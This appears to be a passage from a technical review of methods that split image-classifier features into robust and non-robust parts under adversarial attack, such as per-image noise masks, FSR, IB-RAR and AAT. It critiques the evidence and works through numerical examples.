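The appendix has six such examples, two from each dataset. In all six, the non-robust part of the *clean* picture already gives the class that the attacks later produce. For instance, the non-robust part of the clean deer gives "frog", and that of a clean 7 from SVHN gives "1". Kim and colleagues would say that the attack intensifies a weakness that was already there.

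A simpler explanation is that the split and the attack both lead to the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Suppose a clean picture scores 5 for "deer", 4 for "frog" and 2 for "bird". An attacker has to close a gap of 1 to reach "frog" but 3 to reach "bird". Removing the channels that supply most of the score for "deer" is also likely to leave "frog" with the highest score. One could test this by counting how often the network classifies the non-robust part of a clean picture as the runner-up.

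### What the optimiser is aiming for

Kim and colleagues' formula covers a single unit, and they don't explain how they combine many. Presumably they weight each channel by its activation in the given picture. A plain sum would produce the same image for every picture when applied to the complete feature map, which always contains every channel, but their image changes from deer to frog after the attack.

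If so, the optimiser searches for an image whose features resemble the non-robust part, which the head already labels "frog". In an adversarially trained network, such an image will probably look like a frog. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one picture until its penultimate-layer activations matched those of a second. The result looked like the second picture when the network was adversarially trained, but often still looked like the first when the network was a standard one.

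The frog image may therefore just be the head's prediction in visual form. If so, it adds little to the finding that the non-robust part usually predicts the attacked label. That finding partly follows from how the two parts add up.

### Blending the two parts

Kim and colleagues also visualise mixtures of the two parts,

Z_int = λ·Z_r + (1 − λ)·Z_nr

with λ going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the share of the non-robust part grows, the image changes smoothly from the true class to the class of the adversarial prediction, for example from a deer to a bird. This happens for clean and attacked pictures alike. They infer that imperceptible noise in a picture affects the intermediate features and so changes the prediction.

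Much of this follows from the formula. The two parts add up to Z, so at λ = ½ the mixture is half the complete feature map. If the head only averages and takes weighted sums, and we ignore the constant it adds to each class's score, halving the features halves every score and leaves the prediction unchanged. The midpoint must then give the true label for a correctly classified clean picture and the wrong label the attack produced for a successfully attacked one.

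In the earlier example of an attacked deer, the robust part contributed 3 to "deer" and 1 to "frog", and the non-robust part contributed 1 and 4. The mixture scores 1 + 2λ for "deer" and 4 − 3λ for "frog", so the label changes at λ = 0.6. Any division of the channels into two parts that give different labels would produce a similar change.

The smoothness isn't specific to the split either. Engstrom and colleagues blended the activations of arbitrary pairs of pictures in an adversarially trained network and turned the mixtures back into images. The resulting images also changed plausibly from one picture to the other, without the double-exposure effect of averaging pixels.

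### The t-SNE plots

A t-SNE plot shows each picture's high-dimensional features as a dot on a flat page, arranged so that neighbours in the original space stay close together. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues find that the robust part forms separate clusters for the ten classes, both on clean pictures and under the PGD attack. The non-robust part is partly disorganised on clean pictures and more so under attack. Plots for FGSM, CW and their own attack look similar.

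The method preserves neighbourhoods better than larger distances, so the gaps between clusters and the sizes of clusters mean little. The layout can also change with the settings. Still, the plots fit the accuracies, since features that predict the label 99% of the time should form clear groups.

However, the masks could be producing those groups, because they depend on the true label. Pictures of deer may share a pattern of zeros that places them together regardless of their remaining activations. A t-SNE plot of the masks alone would show whether this happens.

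The non-robust part may look disordered because Kim and colleagues compare the clusters of dots with the true labels. If the non-robust part of an attacked deer resembles that of a frog, its dot should lie among the frogs, where its true label makes it look misplaced. Colouring the dots by the label the network predicts after the attack would be more informative, because clear clusters should then appear if their account is right.

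### Recognisable or incomprehensible?

Kim and colleagues present their images as a correction to Ilyas and colleagues, but the two groups examined different things.

| | Ilyas and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as non-robust | A useful function of the picture whose correlation with the label an attacker can destroy | A channel whose tuned noise level stays at or below the threshold |
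| Network used to find it | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| What a person looks at | A photograph with a very small change | An image optimised to excite the channels, with no limit on the change |

The last row matters most, because a pattern can be invisible in every photograph and still produce a vivid visualisation. Suppose a feature measures the strength of a frog-shaped template in a picture, and that strength, in pixel values, is +0.01 in pictures of frogs and −0.01 in pictures of deer, which is too faint to see. After scaling, the feature's usefulness is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 0.03 can shift the scaled feature by 3, which lowers its correlation with the label to −2. The feature therefore meets the definition of useful and non-robust, but feature visualisation would show the template at full contrast, as a recognisable frog.

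A recognisable visualisation is thus compatible with the claim that people can't see non-robust features in photographs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) put their claim in similar terms when replying to comments in *Discussion and Author Responses*, writing that models rely on features sensitive to patterns "imperceptible to humans". The images would contradict only the stronger claim that such patterns remain meaningless even when amplified.

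Evidence on the stronger claim is mixed. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. It reports that a classifier for which only non-robust features are useful scores well above chance on test pictures in which only robust features are useful. This would suggest that the non-robust part is more like a faint frog than meaningless noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight is not sharp enough or because they cannot grasp fine detail spread across a whole image.

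Goh studied linear features, whose weights can be displayed as an image. He broke CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into component patterns and found that the fine-grained ones were both less useful and less robust. No single component was clearly both useful and non-robust, so he built such a feature by adding up all the components below a certain robustness, each with the sign that matched the label. This sum is made up mostly of fine detail, and he considers it closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

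If non-robust features consist of fine detail, the frequency penalty in Kim and colleagues' method would suppress them. Ilyas and colleagues made this objection in general terms two years earlier, writing that constraints meant to make explanations legible hide predictive features that standard networks use. The simplest check would be to repeat the visualisations without regularisers.

### Legible images from the network as a whole

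Even if the images stayed legible without regularisers, adversarial training might explain this, rather than anything about the non-robust channels. Engstrom and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, mainly on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes. Starting from noise or random photographs, they maximised the activation of single units in the penultimate layer without a regulariser.

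The adversarially trained network produced easily recognisable patterns, while the standard network's images looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting point. In the adversarially trained network, a given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting points, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that pattern. This was also true of randomly chosen units, which suggests that recognisable patterns are common in such networks. Regularisers improved the images from a standard VGG-16, but these remained much harder to recognise.

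Their adversarial training limited the L2 size of the perturbation, while Kim and colleagues limited the L∞ size and used different networks, so the results may not carry over exactly. Still, almost any group of channels in Kim and colleagues' networks would probably give a fairly legible image, and regularisers make this even more likely. Olah and colleagues found that even random combinations of channels in a standard network often look interpretable, although less often than single channels do.

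### What a visualisation leaves out

A visualisation shows what activates a channel most, which may differ from what activated it in a particular photograph. Suppose two channels both respond most strongly to a frog, but one also responds to grass. Their visualisations could be identical, but in a photograph of a deer in a meadow, the grass would activate only one of them, and the frog image would not show why.

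Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the visualisation of a unit can be unrelated to what the unit responds to in photographs. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthetic visualisation. For photographs, the circuit passes on the response of the original unit, such as one for feathers. For visualisations, it passes on the response of an unrelated unit. They could make visualisations of the last layer's units show arbitrary patterns, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

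Nobody tampered with Kim and colleagues' networks, so a check on ordinary networks is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the output classes of an unmodified Inception-V1, fed them back into the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to that class's visualisation as to photographs of other classes, and the similarity to the visualisation rose only in the last third.

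Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the images that cause them, isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of its response to a new image. For a general neural network, it isn't even enough to be sure whether the new response will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This is a worst-case result, so visualisations may still be informative for a particular network. The researchers recommend visualisations for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

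Their similarity check used a network with standard training. An adversarially trained network might do better, especially in late layers such as the one Kim and colleagues split. Running the check on Kim and colleagues' frog images would show whether the network processes them like photographs of frogs.

### The missing comparisons

To link legibility to the split, Kim and colleagues would need images made from random channel sets of the same size. The fairest comparison would use random sets from which the head also predicts "frog" for the same photograph. If these produced equally legible frogs, the tuned noise levels would not explain the result.

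Ilyas and colleagues' claim concerns standard networks, so applying the same procedure to one would be more relevant to the dispute with them. Kim and colleagues report accuracies for standard networks but no images.

Finally, people would have to judge the images without captions. Raters could assign each image to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes without knowing whether it came from the robust part, the non-robust part or a random set. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. This test matters because people often struggle to make sense of feature visualisations, as Geirhos and colleagues note from earlier studies.

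## Masks predicted by a small trained network

The per-image noise procedure needs 200 optimisation steps and the true label for every image, so a deployed classifier could not compute these masks. A small trained network can instead predict a mask from the feature map in a single pass, and it needs true labels only during training. The main example is Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), which Kim, Cho and colleagues designed as a defence against attacks.

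FSR sits after a late layer and trains together with the rest of the network on attacked images. Kim, Lee and Ro froze the network before tuning the noise, so their procedure divides features the network has already learned. In FSR, the features and masks adapt to each other, so the network may learn features that are easy to divide.

### A score for every activation

The mask comes from the Separation Net, a stack of three small convolutional blocks. It takes a feature map f and returns a map r with one score per activation. In the usual CIFAR-10 layout, ResNet-18's last block outputs 512 channels of 4 × 4 activations, so the Separation Net returns 8,192 scores. The noise procedure would tune 512 noise levels for the same block.

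The simplest mask would keep every activation with a positive score and set the rest to zero. Training can't improve such a mask, because a small change in a score usually leaves the mask as it was, and the gradient is then zero. The same zero gradients would hinder an attacker and make the network look more robust than it is. Kim, Cho and colleagues use a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax. With sig(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), which squeezes a score into the range 0 to 1, the mask value is

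m = e^((ln sig(r) + g₁)/τ) / [ e^((ln sig(r) + g₁)/τ) + e^((ln(1 − sig(r)) + g₂)/τ) ]

Here g₁ and g₂ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how close the mask comes to zeros and ones. Since ln sig(r) − ln(1 − sig(r)) = r, the formula reduces to

m = sig( (r + g₁ − g₂)/τ )

During training, the random numbers g₁ and g₂ move activations between the two parts. The mask value exceeds ½ with probability sig(r), which is 50% for a score of 0 and 88% for a score of 2, so training tests activations with scores near 0 in both parts. At test time, g₁ and g₂ take the same fixed value and cancel, leaving m = sig(r/τ). At the chosen τ of 0.1, a score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.993 and a score of −0.5 gives 0.007. A score of 0.2 gives only 0.88, so 12% of that activation goes to the other part.

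When Kim, Cho and colleagues replaced the smooth mask with a hard threshold, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.41% to 44.26%, about the same as for a network without FSR (44.11%).

### How labels define the two parts

Multiplying the feature map by the mask gives the kept part, f⁺ = m·f, and multiplying it by the opposite mask gives the rejected part, f⁻ = (1 − m)·f. A small auxiliary classifier then predicts a label from each part, and the Separation Net learns from the loss

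L_sep = −log p⁺(y) − log p⁻(y′)

The first term trains the kept part to give the true label y. The second trains the rejected part to give y′, the wrong class that the full network scores highest. If the attack on a training picture succeeds, y′ is the label the network predicts.

Suppose there are two classes, and an attacked picture of a deer has one activation that adds 3 to the "deer" score and another that adds 2 to the "frog" score. Keeping the deer activation and rejecting the frog one gives a loss of 0.18. Keeping both raises it to 1.01, and keeping the frog activation while rejecting the deer one raises it to 5.18.

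An activation goes to the rejected part because it supports the wrong class, whether or not an attacker put it there. The loss would be the same if the frog activation came from a green pond in the background that no small perturbation could hide. A fragile activation that still supports "deer" despite the attack goes to the kept part. The training pictures contain real attacks, so misleading activations will often be ones an attacker has changed, but the loss doesn't depend on whether they are.

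Kim, Cho and colleagues found similar robustness when they replaced the wrong-label target with an even one, which trains the rejected part to spread its prediction evenly over all classes. This defines "non-robust" as uninformative instead of misleading. They measured accuracy under an "Ensemble" of attacks, where a picture counts only if the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, CW and two lengths of PGD. The even target reached 47.90%, compared with 48.34% for the wrong-label target and 45.51% without FSR. It also kept clean accuracy at 85.16%, while the wrong-label target lowered it to 81.46%.

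### The accuracy of each part

To test the split, Kim, Cho and colleagues passed one part at a time to the head of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They also measured how closely each part resembles normal features, by predicting its label from a vote among the labels of the five most similar feature maps of natural pictures. The table includes the output of recalibration, a further stage in which another small network adjusts the rejected part.

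| Features passed on | Ensemble | AutoAttack | Vote of five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept part | 47.89% | 45.82% | 66.21% |
| Rejected part | 33.11% | 28.39% | 54.69% |
| Rejected part after recalibration | 46.93% | 44.52% | 66.34% |
| Kept part plus recalibrated part | 48.34% | 46.41% | 70.91% |

The kept part predicts better than the rejected part by every measure, as intended. But its accuracy under attack is about 50 percentage points below the 99.38% that Kim, Lee and Ro reported under PGD for VGG-16's robust part on the same dataset. The networks and attacks differ, and the attacks here seem to target the network with the chosen part already in place, which is a harder test, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The most obvious remaining difference is that FSR has no access to the true label of a test picture, so the gap is further evidence that label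 leakage inflates the earlier figure.

The rejected part's accuracy under attack, 33.11%, is higher than its training would suggest. Its target was always a wrong label, so learning the task perfectly would give it 0%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy may arise because the head is a different classifier from the auxiliary one that guided the split. Kim, Cho and colleagues give these accuracies only under attack, so it is unclear how much the attack lowers each part's accuracy.

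### Useful information in the rejected part

Kim, Cho and colleagues added the recalibration stage to recover useful evidence from the rejected activations. A second three-block network takes the rejected part and computes a correction, which the mask restricts to the rejected positions. The corrected part must then predict the true label. Recalibration raises the rejected part's accuracy under the Ensemble from 33.11% to 46.93%, almost matching the kept part.

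The rise doesn't prove that the evidence was in the rejected activations. The Separation Net processes the whole feature map before choosing positions, so the pattern of zeros in the rejected part can carry information about the kept part. If the Separation Net always rejected the top row for a deer and the bottom row for a frog, the second network could identify the animal from the positions of the zeros alone. Replacing the rejected activations with a nonzero constant, leaving the zeros in place, and retraining the second network would test for this.

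The neighbour vote involves no correction and is more direct evidence. The rejected part reaches 83% of the kept part's accuracy with the vote, compared with 69% with the head. The activations seem to contain information about the label that the head can't use properly. However, the attacks presumably weren't designed to change the vote, and the pattern of zeros could also affect it.

Most of this evidence duplicates what the kept part already provides, since adding the recalibrated part raises accuracy by only about half a point under either set of attacks. Networks trained from the start without recalibration reach 47.32% accuracy under the Ensemble, one point less than the full method.

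Kim, Cho and colleagues also ran a control that is missing for the noise-based masks, replacing the learned selection with a random one.

| Activations that the second network recalibrates | Accuracy under the Ensemble |
|---|---|
| The lowest activations | 46.42% |
| A random selection | 46.77% |
| All activations | 47.60% |
| Those the Separation Net rejects | 48.34% |

The learned selection does best, beating a random one by 1.57 points, so the scores contain some information about which activations need correcting. But the differences are small, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained FSR, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.64 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.30 in the original paper. On CIFAR-100, a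 similar dataset with 100 classes, it lowered a larger network's accuracy by 1.42 points.

### Filtering channels by mutual information

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, use a statistical criterion instead of a learned score, and apply it to whole channels. They first add bottleneck terms to the training loss:

L = cross-entropy + α·Σ I(X;T_l) − β·Σ I(Y;T_l)

T_l is the output of layer l, and the sums run over layers. Here β weights the prediction term and α weights the compression term. Instead of mutual information, the method computes the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, another measure of statistical dependence. It then ranks the channels of the last convolutional layer by their dependence on the labels and sets the lowest 5% to zero, which removes about 26 of 512 channels in VGG-16. The ranking requires many labelled pictures, but the finished mask can be applied to a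 new picture without a label.

The filter removes channels that carry little information about the label, but non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, are predictive. A filter based on exact mutual information would not distinguish the fragile pixel from the sturdy one in the earlier two-class example. Xu and colleagues justify the filter by citing Kim, Lee and Ro's finding that the non-robust part predicts poorly. But that part still predicted well above chance, so the channels Xu and colleagues remove may be quite different from the ones Kim, Lee and Ro classed as non-robust.

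Their experiments without adversarial training separate the effect of the mask from that of the loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Cross-entropy and mask | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Bottleneck loss | 12.39% | 3.85% |
| Bottleneck loss and mask | 35.86% | 5.37% |

The mask has no effect on an ordinary network, but combined with the bottleneck loss it nearly triples VGG-16's accuracy under attack, while clean accuracy falls by only half a point. This could mean that the attack on VGG-16 worked largely through channels with almost no bearing on the label. But the gain on ResNet-18 is only 1.5 points, and some of the attacks may have been weak. In a separate test on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the CW attack lowered accuracy only from 75.05% to 74.09%. Xu and colleagues also don't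 test what the removed channels predict on their own, so their results can't show whether those channels are fragile.

### Splitting activations and masking both portions

A mask value close to zero or one assigns almost all of an activation to one part. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Decoupled Visual Representation Masking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each activation by subtraction. A three-layer network F, modelled on FSR's, computes one portion of the feature map, c₁ = F(f), and the other portion is the remainder, c₂ = f − c₁. For example, an activation of 5 could become 3 and 2. The method then sets random positions in each portion to zero, at rates r₁ and r₂, and adds the two portions back together.

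The whole network trains on attacked pictures with ordinary cross-entropy, and no loss specifies what F should put in each portion. The split comes from the difference between the rates. Suppose r₁ is 0.01 and r₂ is 0.9. A signal of size 1 sent entirely through the first portion arrives 99% of the time, compared with 10% through the second, so the network can lower its loss by sending useful signals through the first. Liu and colleagues observed this when they applied the method to pictures instead of feature maps. As they raised r₂ from 0 to 0.9, recognisable content moved from the second portion to the first.

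They call the first portion "visual discriminative" and the second "non-visual", but the same content can go to either, depending on the rates. Their own settings are unclear, because they recommend a lower rate for the visual portion but report the best results with r₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0.01, which would make the "non-visual" portion the safer one.

In the image version, the visual portion alone gives 51.08% accuracy under PGD and 84.30% clean accuracy. Restoring the other portion changes these to 51.22% and 82.89%, so it adds very little against this attack and lowers clean accuracy. No experiment tests the other portion alone.

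The random masks also make such accuracies hard to trust, because a gradient computed with one random draw may mislead an attacker about the next. Liu and colleagues report 73.03% under AutoAttack but only 56.61% under PGD for the version inside the network, although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. Under an attack adapted to the defence, accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, while the network without the masks lost almost no accuracy. Much of the apparent robustness came from disrupting the attacks, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the split.

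### Newer ways to make the split

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, keep FSR's Gumbel-softmax mask but decide in advance what the fragile part should contain. A filter extracts fine detail from the feature map, and the rest counts as coarse structure. The mask weights the two, and a small network recalibrates only the fine detail. They chose this division after testing networks on images with the finer detail removed. As they restored the detail, a standard network's accuracy under attack rose and then fell, while an adversarially trained network's accuracy soon levelled off. Fine detail may be more fragile on average, but it includes sharp, high-contrast edges, which a small perturbation can't easily remove.

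*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends recalibration to classifiers that combine several views of the same object. It also trains the corrected features to predict the true label.

Gonçalves and colleagues change the definition more substantially in their module, A3. It averages each channel over its grid, and a single layer of weights turns the averages into a Gumbel-softmax mask with one value per channel. The module then rescales both groups of channels instead of removing one. If s₁ is the total size of all activations and s₂ the total size of those in the selected channels, the scaling factor is

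f_m = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

In "attenuation" mode, the module multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f_m and the others by f_m. In "amplification" mode, it multiplies the selected channels by 1 + f_m and the others by 2 − f_m. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f_m is 0.67, so attenuation shrinks the selected channels to 33% and the others to 67%. With the same s₁ and s₂ = 10, f_m is 0.35, so the selected channels shrink to 65% and the others to 35%, which means attenuation doesn't always suppress the selected channels more.

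One loss in this method penalises the network when the attenuated features of an attacked picture predict the true label less well than the amplified features do. Another pulls together the class scores from the attenuated features of clean and attacked pictures, and pushes them away from the scores from the amplified features. The method has no wrong-label target; harmful channels are in effect those that damage the prediction when the module amplifies them.

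Gonçalves and colleagues also report clean accuracy for each group, along with the accuracy of the undivided map from the same network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Features passed to the head | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Selected channels only | 32.40% | 15.13% |
| Other channels only | 85.04% | 46.55% |
| All channels, unscaled | 85.11% | 46.72% |
| All channels, attenuated | 84.37% | 47.28% |

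The selected channels predict well above chance on clean pictures and lose more than half of their accuracy under attack, so they are both informative and fragile. But removing them lowers accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either column, so they neither help nor harm the other channels much. If attacks worked mainly through these channels, removing them should have made the network clearly more robust.

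### Comparison with per-image noise

The procedures differ in what they select, when they use the true label, and what they require of a robust feature.

| Procedure | Unit of selection | Use of the true label | What puts a feature in the robust part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-image noise | Channel, separately for each picture | For every picture it divides | A tuned noise level above the threshold |
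| FSR | Activation, separately for each picture | Training only | Support for the true label on attacked pictures |
| Mutual-information filter | Channel, once for all pictures | Training only | Dependence on the label above the lowest 5% |
| Decoupled masking | A share of each activation | Training only | The network sends it through the safer portion |

Masking individual activations can separate signals that a channel mixes. If a channel responds to a wheel in one corner of a picture and to meaningless texture in another, FSR can keep the first response and reject the second, while the noise procedure must treat both the same way. However, even a single activation may mix a robust signal with a non-robust one, as in Goh's construction, and a mask of zeros and ones cannot separate them. Subtraction could, but decoupled masking trains the network to preserve the signals it relies on, which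 may include both.

FSR does not use the label at test time, so the accuracy of its kept part is a fair estimate of how well the network would do on new pictures with that part alone. It is weaker evidence about the activations themselves, because the Separation Net could first infer a class from the whole feature map and then keep whatever supports that class. The kept part would then reproduce the network's own prediction, right or wrong, and the two accuracies would be close, as they are (47.89% and 48.34%). The mask-only classifier suggested earlier would show how much of the prediction the masks encode.

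FSR uses real attacks and a whole training set, so its idea of robustness is closer to Ilyas and colleagues' definition than tolerance of random noise is. But their definition lets the attacker choose the worst perturbation for each feature, whereas the attacks in FSR's training target the network's prediction. An activation may therefore keep supporting the true label only because others were easier to change. One could check the scores by attacking individual activations directly and seeing whether those with low scores change more easily than those with high scores.

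## Separate encoders and training with a bottleneck

Some researchers train a separate encoder for each kind of feature instead of masking features that a network has already computed. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a code. The training losses are meant to push robust features into one code and non-robust features into another. Both encoders may learn the same content, so each method needs a way to prevent one code from duplicating the other.

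### Two labels for one attacked picture

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that a successful attack changes a picture's non-robust features but not its robust ones. If a tiny perturbation makes a network classify a cat as a dog, the robust features still indicate a cat, but the non-robust features now indicate a dog. The attacked picture can therefore be labelled "cat" for the robust code and "dog" for the non-robust code. Ilyas and colleagues used similar reasoning when they relabelled perturbed pictures with the target class.

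In Adversarial Asymmetric Training (AAT), each encoder is a full image network without its output layer. A small shared classifier makes three predictions: one from both codes, one from the robust code z_r with the non-robust code z_n replaced by zeros, and one from z_n with z_r replaced by zeros. Training on an image x with true label y has four steps.

1. Make all three predictions for the clean picture, with y as the target.
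2. Use PGD to find a perturbation that misleads the prediction from both codes together.
3. If the attack succeeds and gives a wrong label ŷ, train the robust code to predict y for the attacked picture x′ and the non-robust code to predict ŷ.
4. If the attack fails, use only the losses from the clean picture.

With ℓ for cross-entropy, the loss after a successful attack is

L = ℓ(both; x, y) + ℓ(z_r; x, y) + ℓ(z_n; x, y) + ℓ(z_r; x′, y) + ℓ(z_n; x′, ŷ)

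The first three terms treat the codes alike, and training with these terms alone produced no separation. An extended version, AAT++, adds two more attacks, one on the robust code, which must still predict y, and one on the non-robust code, which must predict whatever wrong label the attack produces.

Wang, Li and colleagues use a small example to explain why they keep the non-robust code. Suppose seven features each indicate the right one of two labels 80% of the time, independently of each other. Four have size 0.01 and three have size 1. A majority vote of all seven is right 96.7% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the three large ones. (The paper gives 94.4% and 88.0%, but its formula leaves out part of the binomial probability.) An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 can make all four small features indicate the wrong label, which makes the vote of seven wrong every time and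 leaves the vote of three unchanged.

### The accuracy of each code

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for encoders based on WideResNet-34. The attacks target whichever prediction is under test.

| Prediction from | Clean | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 95.1% | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Adversarially trained network | 90.0% | 39.9% | 84.0% |
| AAT, robust code | 91.1% | 21.7% | 81.7% |
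| AAT, non-robust code | 94.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| AAT++, robust code | 88.7% | 39.9% | 82.5% |
| AAT++, non-robust code | 93.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The non-robust code predicts very well on clean pictures and fails completely under the L∞ attack, so it is both useful and fragile. Kim, Lee and Ro's non-robust part fits that description less well because it was much less accurate on clean pictures. However, a standard network behaves the same way as the non-robust code here. The clean losses reward any predictive feature, so the code may also contain robust features whose effect the attack outweighs.

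Wang, Li and colleagues measure separation by the difference between the two codes' accuracies under attack. Under the L2 attack, the difference is 77.2 points for AAT++ and 50.2 for a standard network and an adversarially trained network trained separately. Under the stronger L∞ attack, both differences are 39.9 points. With the smaller ResNet-18, the difference for AAT++ is 6.4 points larger than for the separate networks under the L2 attack and 2.2 points smaller under the L∞ attack. Training the two encoders together therefore has no consistent advantage over training two networks separately.

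In a further experiment, the L∞ attack targets the combined prediction, and AAT++'s robust code is right 66.4% of the time, 26.5 points more than when the attack targets the code itself. For AAT the difference is 37.8 points. Kim, Lee and Ro's figures for their robust part probably have a similar upward bias, because no attack targeted that part directly.

The combined prediction keeps the clean accuracy of a standard network (94.1% for AAT++) but not the robustness of the robust code, since its accuracy is only 9.8% under the L∞ attack. To benefit from both codes, a user has to know which pictures an attacker has altered. Wang, Li and colleagues propose treating a picture as attacked if the two codes give different labels. On an equal mixture of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would be right half the time, this rule is right 68.8% of the time for AAT++. These attacks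 targeted only the combined prediction. An attacker who knew the rule could look for a perturbation that makes both codes give the same wrong label.

### Why different predictions don't prevent copying

AAT's losses control what the classifier predicts from each code, but not what else the code contains. Suppose both encoders produce the same code, with robust features in its first half and non-robust features in its second half. The classifier's first layer has separate weights for z_r and z_n, so it can use only the first half of z_r and only the second half of z_n. Every term of the loss is then as low as if the codes shared no content.

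One could test for this by freezing the encoders and training a new classifier to predict the attacked label ŷ from the robust code. If it succeeds on new pictures, the robust code also contains the features that the attack changed. Wang, Li and colleagues don't run this test, but they turn the codes back into images using a method from Engstrom and colleagues. The images from the robust code show recognisable objects. Those from the non-robust code look like noise, whereas Kim, Lee and Ro obtained recognisable frogs from their non-robust part.

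### A third code for traces of the attack

In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue that two codes aren't enough, because an attack also leaves traces unrelated to the class. They put these traces in a third, "domain-specific" code, where the two domains are clean and attacked pictures. A shared network computes intermediate features for a clean picture and its attacked version, and three small encoders turn these features into the three codes. They apply several losses to the codes.

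- The *robust* code must predict the true label for both versions of the picture, and another loss keeps the angle between the two versions' codes small.
- The *non-robust* code must predict the true label for the clean picture. For the attacked version, training changes the encoder in the direction that raises the loss on the true label, without specifying which wrong label it should give.
- The *domain-specific* code must reveal to a small network, the discriminator, whether the picture is clean or attacked. The other two encoders learn to hide this.

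A decoder must also rebuild the intermediate features from the three codes, which discourages the encoders from discarding information. During training, the attacks vary in strength, step size and number of steps, so that the robust code doesn't become specialised to a single attack.

Exact copying is harder in this model than in AAT. The same classifier takes both the robust and non-robust codes as input, so identical codes would always give the same label. But the codes could still share information in a different form, and the loss meant to prevent this may not work. To make the codes depend on each other as little as possible, Wang, Deng and colleagues use a KL divergence between each pair of codes. However, a KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, not whether one quantity depends on the other.

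The divergence between two codes does not show whether they are independent. If we toss two fair coins separately, their distributions are the same and the divergence is zero, although neither result depends on the other. If one coin instead lands heads 90% of the time and we always turn the other to the opposite side, the divergence is 2.5 bits, although each result determines the other.

On CIFAR-10, the robust code classifies 83.5% of clean pictures correctly, 58.0% under PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training achieves 86.2%, 45.6% and 44.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the robust code classifies 46.5% of clean pictures correctly and 20.6% under AutoAttack. These are good results for a defence, but the tables don't include the accuracy of the non-robust code, so we can't tell whether it predicts well on clean pictures or how much an attack lowers its accuracy. The main evidence about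 the non-robust code is a t-SNE plot of frog pictures, in which the non-robust codes of clean and attacked pictures form separate groups while the robust codes overlap.

In tests by Wang, Deng and colleagues, the discriminator detects almost every attacked picture, so they send the pictures it classifies as clean to a standard network and all others to the robust code. This raises clean accuracy from 83.5% to 96.2% and lowers accuracy under PGD by only 0.1 points. But an attacker who fools the discriminator can get a perturbed picture sent to the standard network, which has 0% accuracy under PGD. The tests don't include an attack designed to fool both the discriminator and the standard network.

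### A second code for the remainder

The standard information bottleneck discards whatever it doesn't keep. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, save the discarded information in a second, "nuisance" code z_n, with the objective

max I(z;y) − β·I(x;z) − I(z_n;y) + α·I(x;z,z_n)

The first two terms are the usual bottleneck for the main code z. The third removes information about the label from the nuisance code, and the fourth requires the two codes together to describe the whole image. Any detail that helps predict the label must therefore go into the main code.

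The method separates predictive information from the rest. Non-robust features are predictive by definition, so they belong with the predictive information, and the method's nuisance code is very different from the non-robust code of AAT. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a network is fragile if it relies on a few shortcuts, and that a code with every predictive signal will still have some left when a corruption destroys others. This argument for robustness differs from the hope that compression removes fragile features.

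They prove that, under ideal conditions, the main code of a corrupted picture still contains all the information about the label that the original picture had. One condition is that the corruption preserves this information in the picture itself. However, an adversarial perturbation can preserve the information and still fool a classifier. If an attacker flips the sign of a feature in every picture, the feature is as informative as before, because anyone who knows about the flip can reverse it. But a classifier trained on unflipped pictures will be wrong every time.

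The precautions against copying are stronger than in AAT. One small network is trained to predict the label from the nuisance code, and the encoder learns to make that network's predictions uniform over the classes. Another is trained to distinguish pairs of codes from independent Gaussian noise, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Both networks can miss unwanted information that a larger network would find.

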